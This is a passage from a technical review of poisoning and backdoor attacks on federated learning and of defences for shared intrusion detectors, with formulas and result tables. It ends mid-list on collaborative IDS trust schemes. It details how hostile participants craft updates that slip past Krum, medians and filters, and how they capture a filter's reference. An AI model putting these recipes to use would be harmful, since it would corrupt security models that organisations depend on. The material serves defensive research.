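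The shifts also add up over time. If the coordinator adopted this update in each of 100 rounds, the model would drift by 50 standard deviations, although honest training would counteract some of that drift. *PoisonedFL* (2024) argues that earlier attacks lost part of this cumulative effect because they coordinated the attackers within each round but not across rounds.

### A little is enough

The designers of the early robust rules assumed that an attacker had to make a large change to at least one number. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that small changes to many numbers suffice. For each number $j$ in the model, every hostile participant sends

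$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the average and standard deviation of the honest values. The attackers estimate both from the updates their own participants would have sent honestly, so they do not need to see anyone else's.

The size of the shift, $z$, depends on how many honest values must lie further out than the attackers' values for the attackers to control the median. With 24 attackers among 50 participants, a majority is 26, so they need two such honest values. In a normal distribution, 4 per cent of values (two in 50) lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the average, so the attackers can use $z = 1.75$.

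Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on small colour photographs, with 51 participants holding similar data. To damage the model generally, a fifth of the participants shifted every number in their updates by one standard deviation, about twice what the formula allows for that many attackers. Twelve participants kept their shifts within a fifth of a standard deviation to plant a backdoor.

| Rule | Accuracy lost to the general attack | Backdoor success rate |
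|---|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

Accuracy without an attack was 59.6 per cent, so the losses must be relative to that level. Plain averaging did best because it diluted the attackers' shifts with all the honest updates, while Krum often selected a single hostile update and applied it in full. Even with 5 per cent of participants hostile, Krum lost a third of its accuracy. Baruch and colleagues do not recommend returning to plain averaging, since an attacker could have one participant send an enormous update to defeat averaging and use the rest for the subtle attack.

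### Attacks designed around a rule

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) presents a separate attack for each type of aggregation rule. In every round, the attackers estimate whether each model parameter is about to increase or decrease, then push it as far as they can in the opposite direction.

Krum assumes that an update with many close neighbours is probably honest, but attackers can supply those neighbours themselves. With 20 attackers among 100 participants, Krum scores each update by its distance to the nearest 78 others. If the attackers send 20 nearly identical updates, each has 19 neighbours at almost no distance, and only the nearest 59 honest updates add much to its score. The attackers then search for the most harmful update that Krum will still choose.

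The median and trimmed mean rely on the middle values being close to the honest average. Attackers send values just above the highest honest value or just below the lowest, such as 0.89 in the example, which moves the middle towards the attackers' values.

The table gives error rates on handwritten digits with 20 attackers among 100 participants. The attackers knew the aggregation rule but saw only the data and updates of the participants they controlled.

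| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Attack designed for the rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% |

The attack also worked on a small medical dataset, a table of 30 measurements per patient that is closer in form to network flows. Error rates there rose from 2 or 3 per cent to between 14 and 17 per cent under all three rules. These results are consistent with the rules' mathematical guarantees, which, as Fang and colleagues point out, describe how the error shrinks as participants gather more data but leave out constants that can make it large in practice.

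*Fall of Empires* exploits a different gap. When the honest average is close to zero, a result can be as near to it as the guarantees require and still point the wrong way. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes this attack and Baruch and colleagues' in the same form:

$$u_{\text{attack}} = \bar{u} + \zeta\, a$$

where $\bar{u}$ is an estimate of the honest average, $a$ is the direction of the attack and $\zeta$ is its strength. For Baruch and colleagues' attack, $a$ is made up of the standard deviations. For the attack in *Fall of Empires*, $a = -\bar{u}$, so a strength of 1.1 gives $-0.1\,\bar{u}$, a small step backwards.

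Attackers can defeat Krum with a small backward step and the median with a large one. With 12 attackers among 25 participants, the median can point the wrong way once the true slope for every model parameter is below about 29 per cent of the standard deviation among honest participants. Slopes flatten as training converges, so the median becomes easier to defeat. However, in the proofs and the main demonstration, nearly half of the participants are attackers, far more than Fang and colleagues needed.

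The last two attacks, min-max and min-sum, do not require the attacker to know the rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, reasoned that any usable rule has to accept an update that is no further from the honest ones than they are from each other. The min-max attack picks a harmful direction $p$ and finds the largest strength $\gamma$ that satisfies

$$\max_i \lVert \bar{u} + \gamma p - u_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,k} \lVert u_i - u_k \rVert$$

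where $u_i$ and $u_k$ are honest updates known to the attacker. Min-sum is similar but limits the sum of squared distances to the honest updates, which may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update. In the million-number example, min-max permits a shift of about one full standard deviation in every number.

Attackers who could not see the honest participants' updates lowered accuracy on small colour photographs by 44.5 points without knowing the aggregation rule and by 45.6 points when they knew it. Under the same conditions, Baruch and colleagues' attack lowered it by 30.0 points and Fang and colleagues' attack by 11.8. Since knowing the rule added only about one point, a coordinator would gain little by keeping it secret.

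All of these attacks are from 2019 to 2021, and researchers tested them mostly on small image models, so the exact figures are outdated. Later work has found the same weakness, though. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduced an attack that lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 per cent more than other leading attacks did, and warns against treating existing defences as secure.

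### Why backdoors pass more easily

An attacker who wants to ruin a model works against every honest participant, because each of them is training it to do well on ordinary inputs. A backdoor affects only rare inputs, of which honest participants have few or no examples. Their updates therefore barely counteract the change, and the attacker can plant the backdoor with a small shift in the same direction every round. This is why Baruch and colleagues could plant backdoors with shifts a fifth as large as those in their general attack.

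A backdoor is much easier to stop when attackers don't disguise their updates. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, with four participants, the attack success rate was 94.9 per cent under FedAvg, 49.8 per cent under the median or trimmed mean, and 6.4 per cent under Krum. The trigger altered the hostile update enough for Krum to reject it consistently. Krum was the best rule in this test but the worst in Baruch and colleagues' test, where the attackers kept their updates within the spread of the honest ones.

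### Filters and the attacks that answer them

Since general-purpose rules let backdoors through, researchers have built filters that look for signs of one before the coordinator averages the updates:

- FLAME compares the directions of the updates and removes those outside the main group. It then clips the rest and adds noise.
- DeepSight runs random inputs through each participant's model and groups models that respond alike. It also uses changes in the output layer to estimate which labels each participant trained on.
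- FreqFed converts each update into frequencies, much as audio compression does with sound, and looks for unusual patterns in the low ones.
- FLShield groups similar updates and checks whether a group makes the model worse on any particular class.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* that the leading defences of the time focused on single-round attacks and failed against attackers who spread the change over many rounds. Their filter scores each layer of a model separately, because a suspicious layer can go unnoticed when the coordinator compares whole models.

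*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) took the gradual approach further with an attack called MIGO. The hostile participants wait until training has nearly converged, then train mostly on correctly labelled data. They estimate the size of honest updates from recent changes in the shared model and keep their own updates about as large. If a filter mainly examines one layer, they make that layer resemble an honest participant's and put the backdoor in other layers.

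Neves tested MIGO against ten defences on small colour photographs. Three of the ten participants in each round were hostile, and the attack lasted 300 rounds. One backdoor made the model classify all dogs as trucks. Another made it classify a single airline's aeroplanes as trucks, and those aeroplanes hardly appeared in the honest participants' data. The table shows each backdoor's highest success rate and its rate 600 rounds after the attack ended.

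| Defence | Dogs, highest | Dogs, 600 rounds later | Airline, highest | Airline, 600 rounds later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Krum | 94.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| FLAME | 88.6% | 13.1% | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSight | 71.6% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 93.6% |
| FreqFed | 92.2% | 14.4% | 99.0% | 73.4% |
| FLShield | 81.8% | 0.0% | 98.5% | 84.1% |

Honest participants gradually corrected the first backdoor because they had plenty of dog pictures, but they had almost no data to correct the second. A backdoor involving network attacks that few members of a federation have seen would be similarly hard to correct.

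A third backdoor made the model classify dogs as cats when no honest participant had any pictures of dogs. Its success rate exceeded 90 per cent under every defence, but that figure exaggerates the attack's effect. When FreqFed blocked an older attack, the model still classified about 66 per cent of dogs as cats, presumably because cats were the most similar class it had learned.

The comparison also favours the attacker because Neves tuned MIGO to each defence and kept the share of hostile participants the same in every round. Neves tested only images and text. The closest evidence on network flows is Tusar and Sazid's experiment, in which the defences' success against a large trigger varied widely between datasets. Neither experiment shows how well FLAME or FreqFed would protect an intrusion detector from an attacker who had studied the filter.

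### Do attackers control enough participants?

Most of these experiments assume that attackers control a fifth or more of the participants. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) called this unrealistic for large federations in *Back to the Drawing Board*. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of them. They estimated that attackers could realistically control no more than 0.1 per cent of participants if they poison data, and 0.01 per cent if they take over devices and send arbitrary updates.

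At those levels, attacks intended to ruin the model had little effect. Under plain averaging, arbitrary updates from 0.01 per cent of participants lowered accuracy from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent on small colour photographs and from 85.4 to 76.4 per cent on shopping records. Norm clipping did as well as the more elaborate Multi-Krum and trimmed mean, and with any of the three, no attack at a realistic level lowered accuracy by more than about one point.

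The protection comes mainly from sampling. In one test with 34,000 participants, the coordinator drew 50 per round. If 0.01 per cent of participants are hostile, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker, and honest participants can use the other rounds to repair the damage.

Sampling gives no such protection to a federation of ten organisations, because a hostile member takes part in every round. That one member is 10 per cent of the federation, a thousand times the 0.01 per cent limit. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested federations of 50 organisations, but only against customers who supply poisoned data, and found no effect. They dismissed the possibility that an organisation would send arbitrary updates, arguing that banks and hospitals sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. They also argued that large data breaches are short-lived and let intruders steal information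 but not change infrastructure.

That reasoning may suit a federation that predicts credit risk, but it is much less convincing for one that detects intrusions. Members of an intrusion-detection federation expect break-ins, and an intruder who stays has a direct reason to tamper with the detector.

Household devices fall between phones and organisations. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone able to build a large botnet could make money more easily through fraud or ransomware than by poisoning a model. In the attack on DÏoT, though, the infected devices were the botnet that the attacker wanted to hide, so poisoning the detector took little extra effort. The attack still needed infected devices behind about a fifth of the gateways, which supports the point that small shares do limited harm.

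The argument also covers only attacks that aim to ruin the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite leading defences, even though it fails to ruin an unprotected model. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) tested backdoors planted by an attacker with few opportunities to attack. Their attacker simulates the honest updates likely to follow its own and chooses changes that those updates will not overwrite. With 100 hostile contributions out of 20,000, the backdoor still worked 60 per cent of the time at the end of training, compared with 20 per cent for an older method. The attack got past norm clipping but not the other defences they tried.

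MIGO worked with even less access, but against a federation with no defence. A single hostile participant among 1,000 took part in about 15 of 1,000 rounds, and its backdoors succeeded 79 to 97 per cent of the time. In another undefended federation, of 20 organisations, four hostile members achieved success rates above 90 per cent with the airline and dog-to-cat backdoors.

A federation of phones can therefore reasonably rely on clipping against attackers who want to ruin its model, but a security federation of ten companies should plan for at least one hostile member in every round and for backdoor attacks.

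### Errors that make defences look strong

Many evaluations use an attack that is too weak. Fang and colleagues found that label flipping left Krum with an error rate of 10 per cent, slightly lower than with no attack, while a stronger attack raised it to 75 per cent. Testing only label flipping would have missed that rise. A new defence therefore also needs to be tested against an attack designed to defeat it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed such an attack against their own filter, and it caused the largest loss of accuracy they measured for the filter on photographs, 6.1 points.

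In experiments, researchers often tell the coordinator how many attackers there are. Fang and colleagues did so deliberately, to find out how much harm their attack could do to a well-prepared defender. When researchers test a proposed defence this way, their results don't show what happens if the coordinator guesses the number wrong.

Scoring can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Shejwalkar and colleagues record the highest accuracy a model reaches in any round, so a model that climbed to 85 per cent and then collapsed would still score 85. That score would be misleading for an intrusion detector that keeps training, because its performance depends on the current version of the model.

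Too few repetitions can make a defence look reliable when it is not. In the aircraft-engine study, Krum's average prediction error was 23.81 under each of three attacks (label flipping and two kinds of reversed update), with a standard deviation of 10.01 across runs. These identical results suggest that Krum rejected the attacker every time and that the variation came from which honest participant it chose. A single run with a lucky choice would have made Krum look much better than its average.

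A high detection rate can be just as misleading. Neves tested the older model-replacement attack against FreqFed. The defense removed every hostile update in 299 of 300 rounds, but in the remaining round it accepted all three hostile updates and rejected every honest one. The dog-to-truck backdoor reached a success rate of 89 per cent.

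## Can the coordinator tell an unusual site from a hostile one?

A coordinator that receives only updates cannot reliably tell an unusual honest site from a hostile one, because a hostile site can send the same updates an unusual honest site would. This matters for a shared detector because the unusual site may be the only one that has encountered a new attack.

Honest sites differ partly because they run different equipment. Normal traffic in a hospital full of infusion pumps looks little like normal traffic at a pipeline station. Sites also face different attacks, in different amounts, and their analysts may label the same traffic differently. One company may record a vulnerability scan as an attack, while another recognises it as a routine audit. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* adds that sites hold different amounts of data, and that a model trained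 for several passes between rounds drifts towards what suits its own site.

Suppose only one of ten sites has seen traffic from a certain botnet. That site's update raises by 1 the weight that links this traffic to an alarm, and the other nine sites leave the weight unchanged. A plain average raises it by 0.1, and later rounds can raise it further. The median and the trimmed mean give a change of 0, and Krum selects one of the nine updates that leave the weight unchanged, so under these three rules the shared model learns nothing about the botnet even though every site was honest.

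### Robust rules can fail with nobody attacking

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) measured this failure on handwritten digits. In one test, 20 honest participants held different digits, and each digit was rarer than the one before. In another, the digits were equally common, but five of the 25 participants were hostile and copied one honest participant's updates, so no filter could remove the copies without also removing the original.

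| Rule | Accuracy, no attackers | Accuracy, copying attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% |

When participants held similar data, no rule fell below 90 per cent in either test. When their data differed and there were no attackers, the worst rules learned only the two or three most common digits.

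Thein, Shiraishi and Morii (2024), in *Personalized federated learning-based intrusion detection system*, found the same weakness on N-BaIoT, the household-device traffic that Rey and colleagues used. Half of their 20 sites held only benign traffic. With no attackers, FedAvg classified 97.9 per cent of the test traffic correctly, compared with 78.1 per cent for the trimmed mean, 77.8 for multi-Krum and 74.5 for the median. FL-Defender, which uses the last layer of each model to identify attackers, scored 52.9 per cent, exactly the share of benign traffic in the test set, so the intrusion detector had stopped raising alarms.

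The failure depends on how the sites differ. When Thein and colleagues randomly drew a very uneven mixture of traffic for each site, every method scored about 98 or 99 per cent with no attackers present.

### An error that no rule can avoid

Some error is unavoidable even when only one site in ten is doubtful, for the same reason that no rule can tolerate half the sites being hostile. In the botnet example, the correct result is 0.1 if the unusual site is honest and 0 if it is hostile, so any rule will be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases.

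The same argument works for any share of unusual sites. Let a share $\delta$ of the sites send the value $a$ while the rest send 0. The right answer is $\delta a$ if everyone is honest and 0 if the unusual sites are hostile, so the error in one case is at least $\delta a/2$. If everyone is honest, the variance among the sites is $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)a^2$. Writing the error in terms of that variance gives:

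$$\text{squared error} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta^2 a^2}{4} \;=\; \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)}$$

The unavoidable error therefore grows with the share of sites that might be hostile and with the differences among honest ones. With one site in ten and $a = 1$, the variance is 0.09 and the squared error is at least 0.0025, so the error is at least 0.05, as found above.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a limit of this form for training as a whole. For any training method, there are federations in which the squared slope remaining at the end of training is at least proportional to $\delta\zeta^2$. More rounds or computing power do not lower this limit. Some methods come within a constant factor of it, so a coordinator can keep the error from being much larger than necessary.

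That theory assumes a fixed cap on how much honest slopes differ. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) point out that this cap excludes even ordinary least-squares regression. They proved that, under a more realistic description of the differences, a federation can break down even when fewer than half its participants are hostile. The usual threshold of one-half is therefore too optimistic when sites differ a lot.

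If a single model can fit every honest site's data perfectly, the honest sites' gradients all shrink to zero as training approaches that model, and an attacker's update stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the best model despite some attackers, and they expect large neural networks usually to meet this condition. The condition fails when two sites give the same traffic opposite labels, because no model can fit both.

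### Ten simulated oilfield sites

*PVBRF-ID*, the October 2026 study of oilfield networks, measured how often a defence excludes unusual sites and how well it resists attack. The data came from Edge-IIoTset, a public collection of industrial traffic with one normal class and 14 types of attack. The researchers divided about 223,000 flows unevenly among ten simulated sites, so that attacks made up between 14 and 95 per cent of a site's traffic. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, each of which divided the data differently.

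Sharing raised macro-F1 from 0.536 for a detector trained at one site to 0.706 for FedAvg, close to the 0.716 of a detector trained on all the data together. Recall rose from 73 to 100 per cent for man-in-the-middle attacks and from 38 to 61 per cent for password attacks. Excluding a site could lose some of this gain.

The study's own defence is a filter. The coordinator trains the current model on a root dataset of 1,500 clean flows, which gives a reference update $r$. It accepts a site's update $u_i$ only if:

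$$\lVert u_i \rVert \le 3.5\,\lVert r \rVert \qquad \text{and} \qquad \cos(u_i, r) \ge -0.3$$

The update may be at most 3.5 times as long as the reference and may point up to about 107 degrees away from it. The angle limit is deliberately loose to admit honest sites with unusual traffic.

To see which sites each method excluded, the researchers ranked them by how much their traffic mix differed from the root dataset's. These runs included no attacks.

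| Method | Honest updates rejected | Most typical third accepted | Most atypical third accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multi-Krum | 30.0% | 93.5% | 40.7% |
| Filter, length limit 1.5 | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% |
| Filter, length limit 2.5 | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| Filter, length limit 3.5 | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

Multi-Krum was set to assume three attackers, so it discarded three updates in every round, usually from atypical sites. This did little damage to the detector, whose macro-F1 of 0.690 was only 0.016 below FedAvg's. That may be because an atypical site still had its update accepted in about 12 of the 30 rounds. *PVBRF-ID* describes the excluded sites as the ones that carry rare attacks, but its ranking measures any unusual mixture, including too much of something common. It also gives no recall figures for individual attacks under multi-Krum, so the effect on rare attacks is unknown.

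The next table adds attackers. Those in the "reversed" column flipped the direction of their honest update and made it four times as long. The adaptive attackers knew the filter's limits and sent updates that stayed just within those limits while raising the model's error. The last column gives the attack success rate of a backdoor that two sites planted, and the other columns give macro-F1.

| Method | No attack | Reversed, 2 of 10 | Adaptive, 2 of 10 | Adaptive, 3 of 10 | Backdoor success |
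|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FedAvg | 0.706 | 0.091 | 0.393 | 0.046 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.597 | 0.05 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.683 | 0.693 | 0.40 |
| Filter | 0.708 | 0.696 | 0.645 | 0.571 | 1.00 |
| Filter with clipping | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.665 | 0.641 | 0.99 |

The filter never rejected the adaptive attackers, but it limited the harm they did because they had to keep their updates short and could not point them directly backwards. Clipping accepted updates to the length of the reference reduced the harm further. Tightening the angle limit to 90 degrees raised macro-F1 against three attackers from 0.571 to 0.640, but it also rejected 16.5 per cent of honest updates when nobody was attacking. A coordinator that tightens the limit to constrain hostile sites therefore also loses more of the unusual ones.

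Multi-Krum's score of 0.693 against three adaptive attackers overstates its robustness. The attackers had designed their updates to pass the filter, and *PVBRF-ID* acknowledges that nobody tried an attack designed for multi-Krum. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that such an attack could do far more harm. Multi-Krum was also set to discard exactly three updates, the same as the number of attackers. When it discarded the three hostile updates, it kept those from all seven honest sites. That would explain why it scored slightly higher under attack than without one.

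Backdoors passed the filter because their updates were short and pointed in nearly the same direction as the reference. The trimmed mean did best, probably because it cut three values from each end and there were only two attackers. Attackers who kept every number within the honest range might get past it. Under multi-Krum, the backdoor worked either almost always or almost never, depending on the seed. *PVBRF-ID* reports five seeds of each kind, although the average of 0.40 would fit four successes and six failures better. An operator gets only one division of the data, so that average is a poor guide to what they would see in practice.

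Combining clipping with noise and a cap on how far each number could move cut backdoor success to 0.15, meaning that about one in seven attack flows carrying the trigger still passed as normal. It also lowered macro-F1 to 0.680.

The test conditions favored the filter in one respect, because the root dataset came from the same collection as the sites' traffic and contained every class in proportion. A real operator would have to record a root dataset on a test network, and that dataset might lack the attacks that make a site unusual.

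### How attackers captured the reference

A coordinator without a root dataset could use the previous round's combined update as its reference. *PVBRF-ID* tried this with the 90-degree limit, and two adaptive attackers reduced macro-F1 to 0.012. The filter rejected 85 per cent of honest updates with two attackers and 97 per cent with three.

The attack works because accepted updates determine the next reference. Suppose eight honest sites send updates of length 1 along the reference, and two attackers send updates of length 3 almost at right angles to it. All ten pass the filter, and their average becomes the new reference, about 37 degrees towards the attackers' side. An honest site whose update lies 60 degrees to the other side of the old reference is now 97 degrees from the new one, so the filter rejects it. The attackers can then turn the reference further in the next round, because the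 average includes fewer honest updates.

This version rejected 21 per cent of honest updates even without attackers. The root dataset prevented the collapse because attackers cannot change the data the reference comes from.

### Blending updates before combining them

As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, which makes updates more alike before the coordinator applies a robust rule. The coordinator randomly divides the participants into small groups, averages the updates in each group and applies the rule to the averages. Without attackers, using groups of two raised the median's accuracy on the unevenly distributed digits from 80.4 to 95.6 per cent, and Krum's from 89.9 to 93.3. Under the copying attack, Krum's accuracy rose from 37.3 to 53.2 per cent, which is still poor.

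The method depends on attackers being scarce, because one hostile update contaminates its whole group. If ten sites are paired at random and three are hostile, there is a two-thirds chance that each hostile site is in a different pair, so that they contaminate three of the five averages, a majority.

Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest updates and involves no randomness. Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods on handwritten digits, with 17 participants who held very different data, four of them hostile. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.0 per cent.

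| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing gave the best worst-case accuracy for every rule. The figures are the highest accuracy each run reached at any point, so the final models may have been less accurate.

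The guarantee is less impressive for a small federation. If a rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$, Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing gives it a coefficient of at most:

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$$

For the median with one attacker among 100 participants, this lowers the limit from about 4.1 to 0.4. With one attacker among ten, the limit rises from 5.1 to 5.4, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

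Blending also does little for a site that is the only one to have seen an attack. In the botnet example, pairing the sites gives one average of 0.5 and four of 0, so the median is still 0. Mixing with $f = 1$ changes the unusual site's value to 1/9 and leaves the other nine at 0, so the median is again 0. Both methods work best when every site is unusual in its own way and the differences cancel out. Centered clipping keeps some of the lone site's contribution. One step from 0 with a radius of 0.5 gives 0.05, halfway between the right answer if the site is hostile (0) and the right answer if it is honest (0.1). But a lone attacker gets the same influence, and over many rounds that may be enough to plant a backdoor.

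### Looking for structure among the updates

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, assume that honest training moves the model in a limited number of directions. Their coordinator keeps the last 50 combined updates and finds the main directions in which they vary. It runs Krum on the part of each new update that lies along those directions, then rejects any selected update whose remaining part is too large.

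The SpectralKrum paper tests its method on small colour photographs, with two hostile participants among the ten drawn each round. Without an attack, SpectralKrum's accuracy averaged 44.5 per cent over training, compared with 51.7 for multi-Krum and 57.8 for the geometric median. Against an attack built to imitate honest directions, SpectralKrum did better than the geometric median, 49.7 per cent to 39.6, but plain multi-Krum reached 51.0. Against label flipping, SpectralKrum did worse than the geometric median, 39.0 per cent to 57.1, because flipped labels produce updates that lie along the usual directions.

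The assumption suits a security federation badly, because an update that teaches the model about a new attack may well point in a direction that past updates never took, and the filter would then discard it. The filter also takes its reference from earlier combined updates, as did the version of the oilfield filter that attackers captured. An attack that slowly shifted SpectralKrum's history did not cause a similar collapse, but Tripathi and colleagues warn that attackers who follow the history more closely might defeat the filter.

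Clustering assumes that honest sites fall into recognisable groups, and filtering by cluster can fail badly when they don't. In the same tests, a defence that clustered updates and kept one cluster averaged 46.5 per cent accuracy without an attack and 19.7 per cent when attackers reversed their updates.

A coordinator can instead keep every group and train a separate model for each, much as DÏoT does for each type of device. A pumping station is then compared only with other pumping stations. But because the groups are smaller, each attacker has more influence on its group's model. One hostile site among 20 is 5 per cent of the federation but a quarter of a group of four. And if a single site has experienced an attack, the other groups' models do not benefit from its data.

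### Fitting the model to each site

With a personal model, a site may benefit from shared training without accepting the federation's whole model. The site might share the layers that extract patterns from traffic and train the final layer, which makes the decision, itself. Its detector would then keep what it had learned from a rare attack even if the coordinator rejected the site's update. Other sites would gain little protection, though, and a poisoned shared layer could still do harm.

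Thein and colleagues use a milder form, in which each site trains with an extra correction for its own mixture of traffic so that a site with mostly benign flows does not learn to classify everything as benign. The coordinator still combines the sites' models into one detector. It first averages all the models and treats those closest to the average as suspect, on the reasoning that a successful attack must have pulled the average towards itself. It then compares every model with the middle of the remaining ones.

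With half the sites holding only benign traffic and 30 per cent of sites hostile, the defence kept accuracy between 98.4 and 99.2 per cent under five attacks. When attackers relabelled attack traffic as benign, multi-Krum scored 63.7 per cent. With 40 per cent of sites hostile, the defence failed against one of the five attacks. All five were crude (flipped labels, reversed updates or one constant sent for every number), and they suit a detector built on the assumption that attackers dominate the average. A quiet backdoor might not move the average enough for that assumption to hold.

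### Testing each site's model

The coordinator can also judge each model by what it detects. In *WeiDetect* (Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues, 2025), the coordinator uses its own validation dataset to calculate an F1 score for every site's model. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve often used to model failures, to the scores. It keeps a set number of models with the highest cumulative probability, meaning the share of the distribution below their score. Because that probability always rises with the score, ranking the models by their F1 scores on the validation data would select the same ones.

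WeiDetect did well in tests with three hostile sites among 20. On CIC-Darknet2020, a collection of ordinary, VPN and Tor traffic, the attackers altered 10 per cent of their examples of one class. Recall for that class fell from 76.1 to 3.6 per cent under FedAvg but was 74.6 per cent under WeiDetect. When attackers flipped half their labels for one class, recall was 73.0 per cent under WeiDetect but fell to zero under Krum, multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME.

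Even so, the method doesn't separate unusual sites from hostile ones. Sameera K. M. and colleagues acknowledge that an honest site with few examples of some classes can produce a model that looks malicious, and their defence deliberately removes both kinds. Their validation dataset makes the problem worse for rare attacks, because it contains only examples that a model has already classified correctly with more than 90 per cent confidence. If a site's model has just learned to recognise a new botnet, its score doesn't rise, and it may fall if the site has seen little else.

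A federation of known companies could ask such a site for a few labelled samples of the botnet and add them to the validation data. The site would have to reveal some of its traffic, and the coordinator would need another way to check that the samples were genuine.

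## How do collaborating intrusion detection systems decide whom to trust?

Collaborating intrusion detection systems can test one another with questions whose answers they already know. These systems share advice instead of a model. When one is unsure about an event, it asks selected peers to rate how dangerous the event looks and combines their ratings. Federated learning has no equally simple test, because nobody knows in advance exactly what an honest update should be.

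The idea of testing peers goes back to 2008, when *Trust Management for Host-based Collaborative Intrusion Detection* (Fung, Baysal and colleagues) described a scheme in which each system judges its peers from its own experience. *Dirichlet-Based Trust Management for Effective Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks* (Fung, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) gave the scheme a statistical basis.

### Scoring the answers

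Each system mixes test messages, which later papers call challenges, into its real requests for advice. The sender already knows the right rating for a test, perhaps because it describes a past intrusion that an administrator has confirmed. If peers can't tell tests from real requests, a malicious peer risks exposure with every false answer. Answers to real requests also count towards a peer's record once an administrator has established what happened.

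Ratings run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (highly dangerous). The system scores each reply by how close it is to the correct rating, and an error lowers the score more if the test was easy or the reply was too low. With the settings Fung and colleagues used, on a test of medium difficulty with a correct rating of 0.5, a reply of 0.8 scores 0.37 and a reply of 0.2 scores 0.23.

The system sorts these scores into levels and keeps a running count for each level. It then uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of estimating the probabilities of several outcomes from counts, to predict how good the peer's next reply will be. After the $n$th reply, it updates the counts $\gamma$ and the trust value $T$, which serves as the peer's reputation score:

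$$\gamma^{(n)} = \lambda^{\Delta t}\,\gamma^{(n-1)} + S_n \qquad\qquad T = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\gamma_i}{\sum_i \gamma_i}$$

Here $S_n$ adds 1 to the level of the new reply, $\Delta t$ is the time since the previous reply, and $w_i$ is the weight of level $i$. The forgetting factor $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts older evidence. A new peer starts with equal counts at every level, so its trust begins in the middle of the range.

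The system also calculates the uncertainty, $\sigma$, of its trust estimate, $T$, and uses a peer's advice only if $T - 2\sigma$ reaches a threshold, which was 0.8 in the simulations. It then averages the accepted ratings, weighted by trust. If peers with trust values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 rate an event 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the result is 0.61, while a plain average would give 0.60. Every accepted peer has a trust value between 0.8 and 1, so the weights make little difference and most of the protection comes from the threshold.

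### How fast trust falls after a betrayal

Suppose replies have only two levels, truthful with a weight of 1 and false with a weight of 0. Fung and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 0.9 but do not give the unit of time, so this example treats each reply as one unit. After a long run of truthful replies, the truthful count settles at 10, because each new reply shrinks it to 9 and adds 1. One false reply then leaves counts of 9 truthful and 1 false, so trust falls to 0.9. A second leaves 8.1 and 1.9, and trust falls to 0.81.

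With two levels and counts that add up to 10, the uncertainty is $\sigma = \sqrt{T(1-T)/11}$. The last column shows what would happen to a peer that had given 100 truthful replies if there were no forgetting.

| False replies in a row | Trust, $T$ | $T - 2\sigma$ | Trust without forgetting |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
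| 5 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.95 |

A peer's trust drops below 0.8 after three false replies if the system uses forgetting, and after 26 if it doesn't. With the allowance for uncertainty, the system excludes the peer after one false reply.

Forgetting erases false replies as quickly as truthful ones, though. After three false replies, three truthful ones are enough to bring $T$ back above 0.8, but 15 are needed to bring $T - 2\sigma$ above it. In this example, the allowance for uncertainty, rather than the forgetting factor, makes trust slow to recover.

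### Attacks the scheme was designed for

Fung and colleagues list five attacks that a member of the network might attempt:

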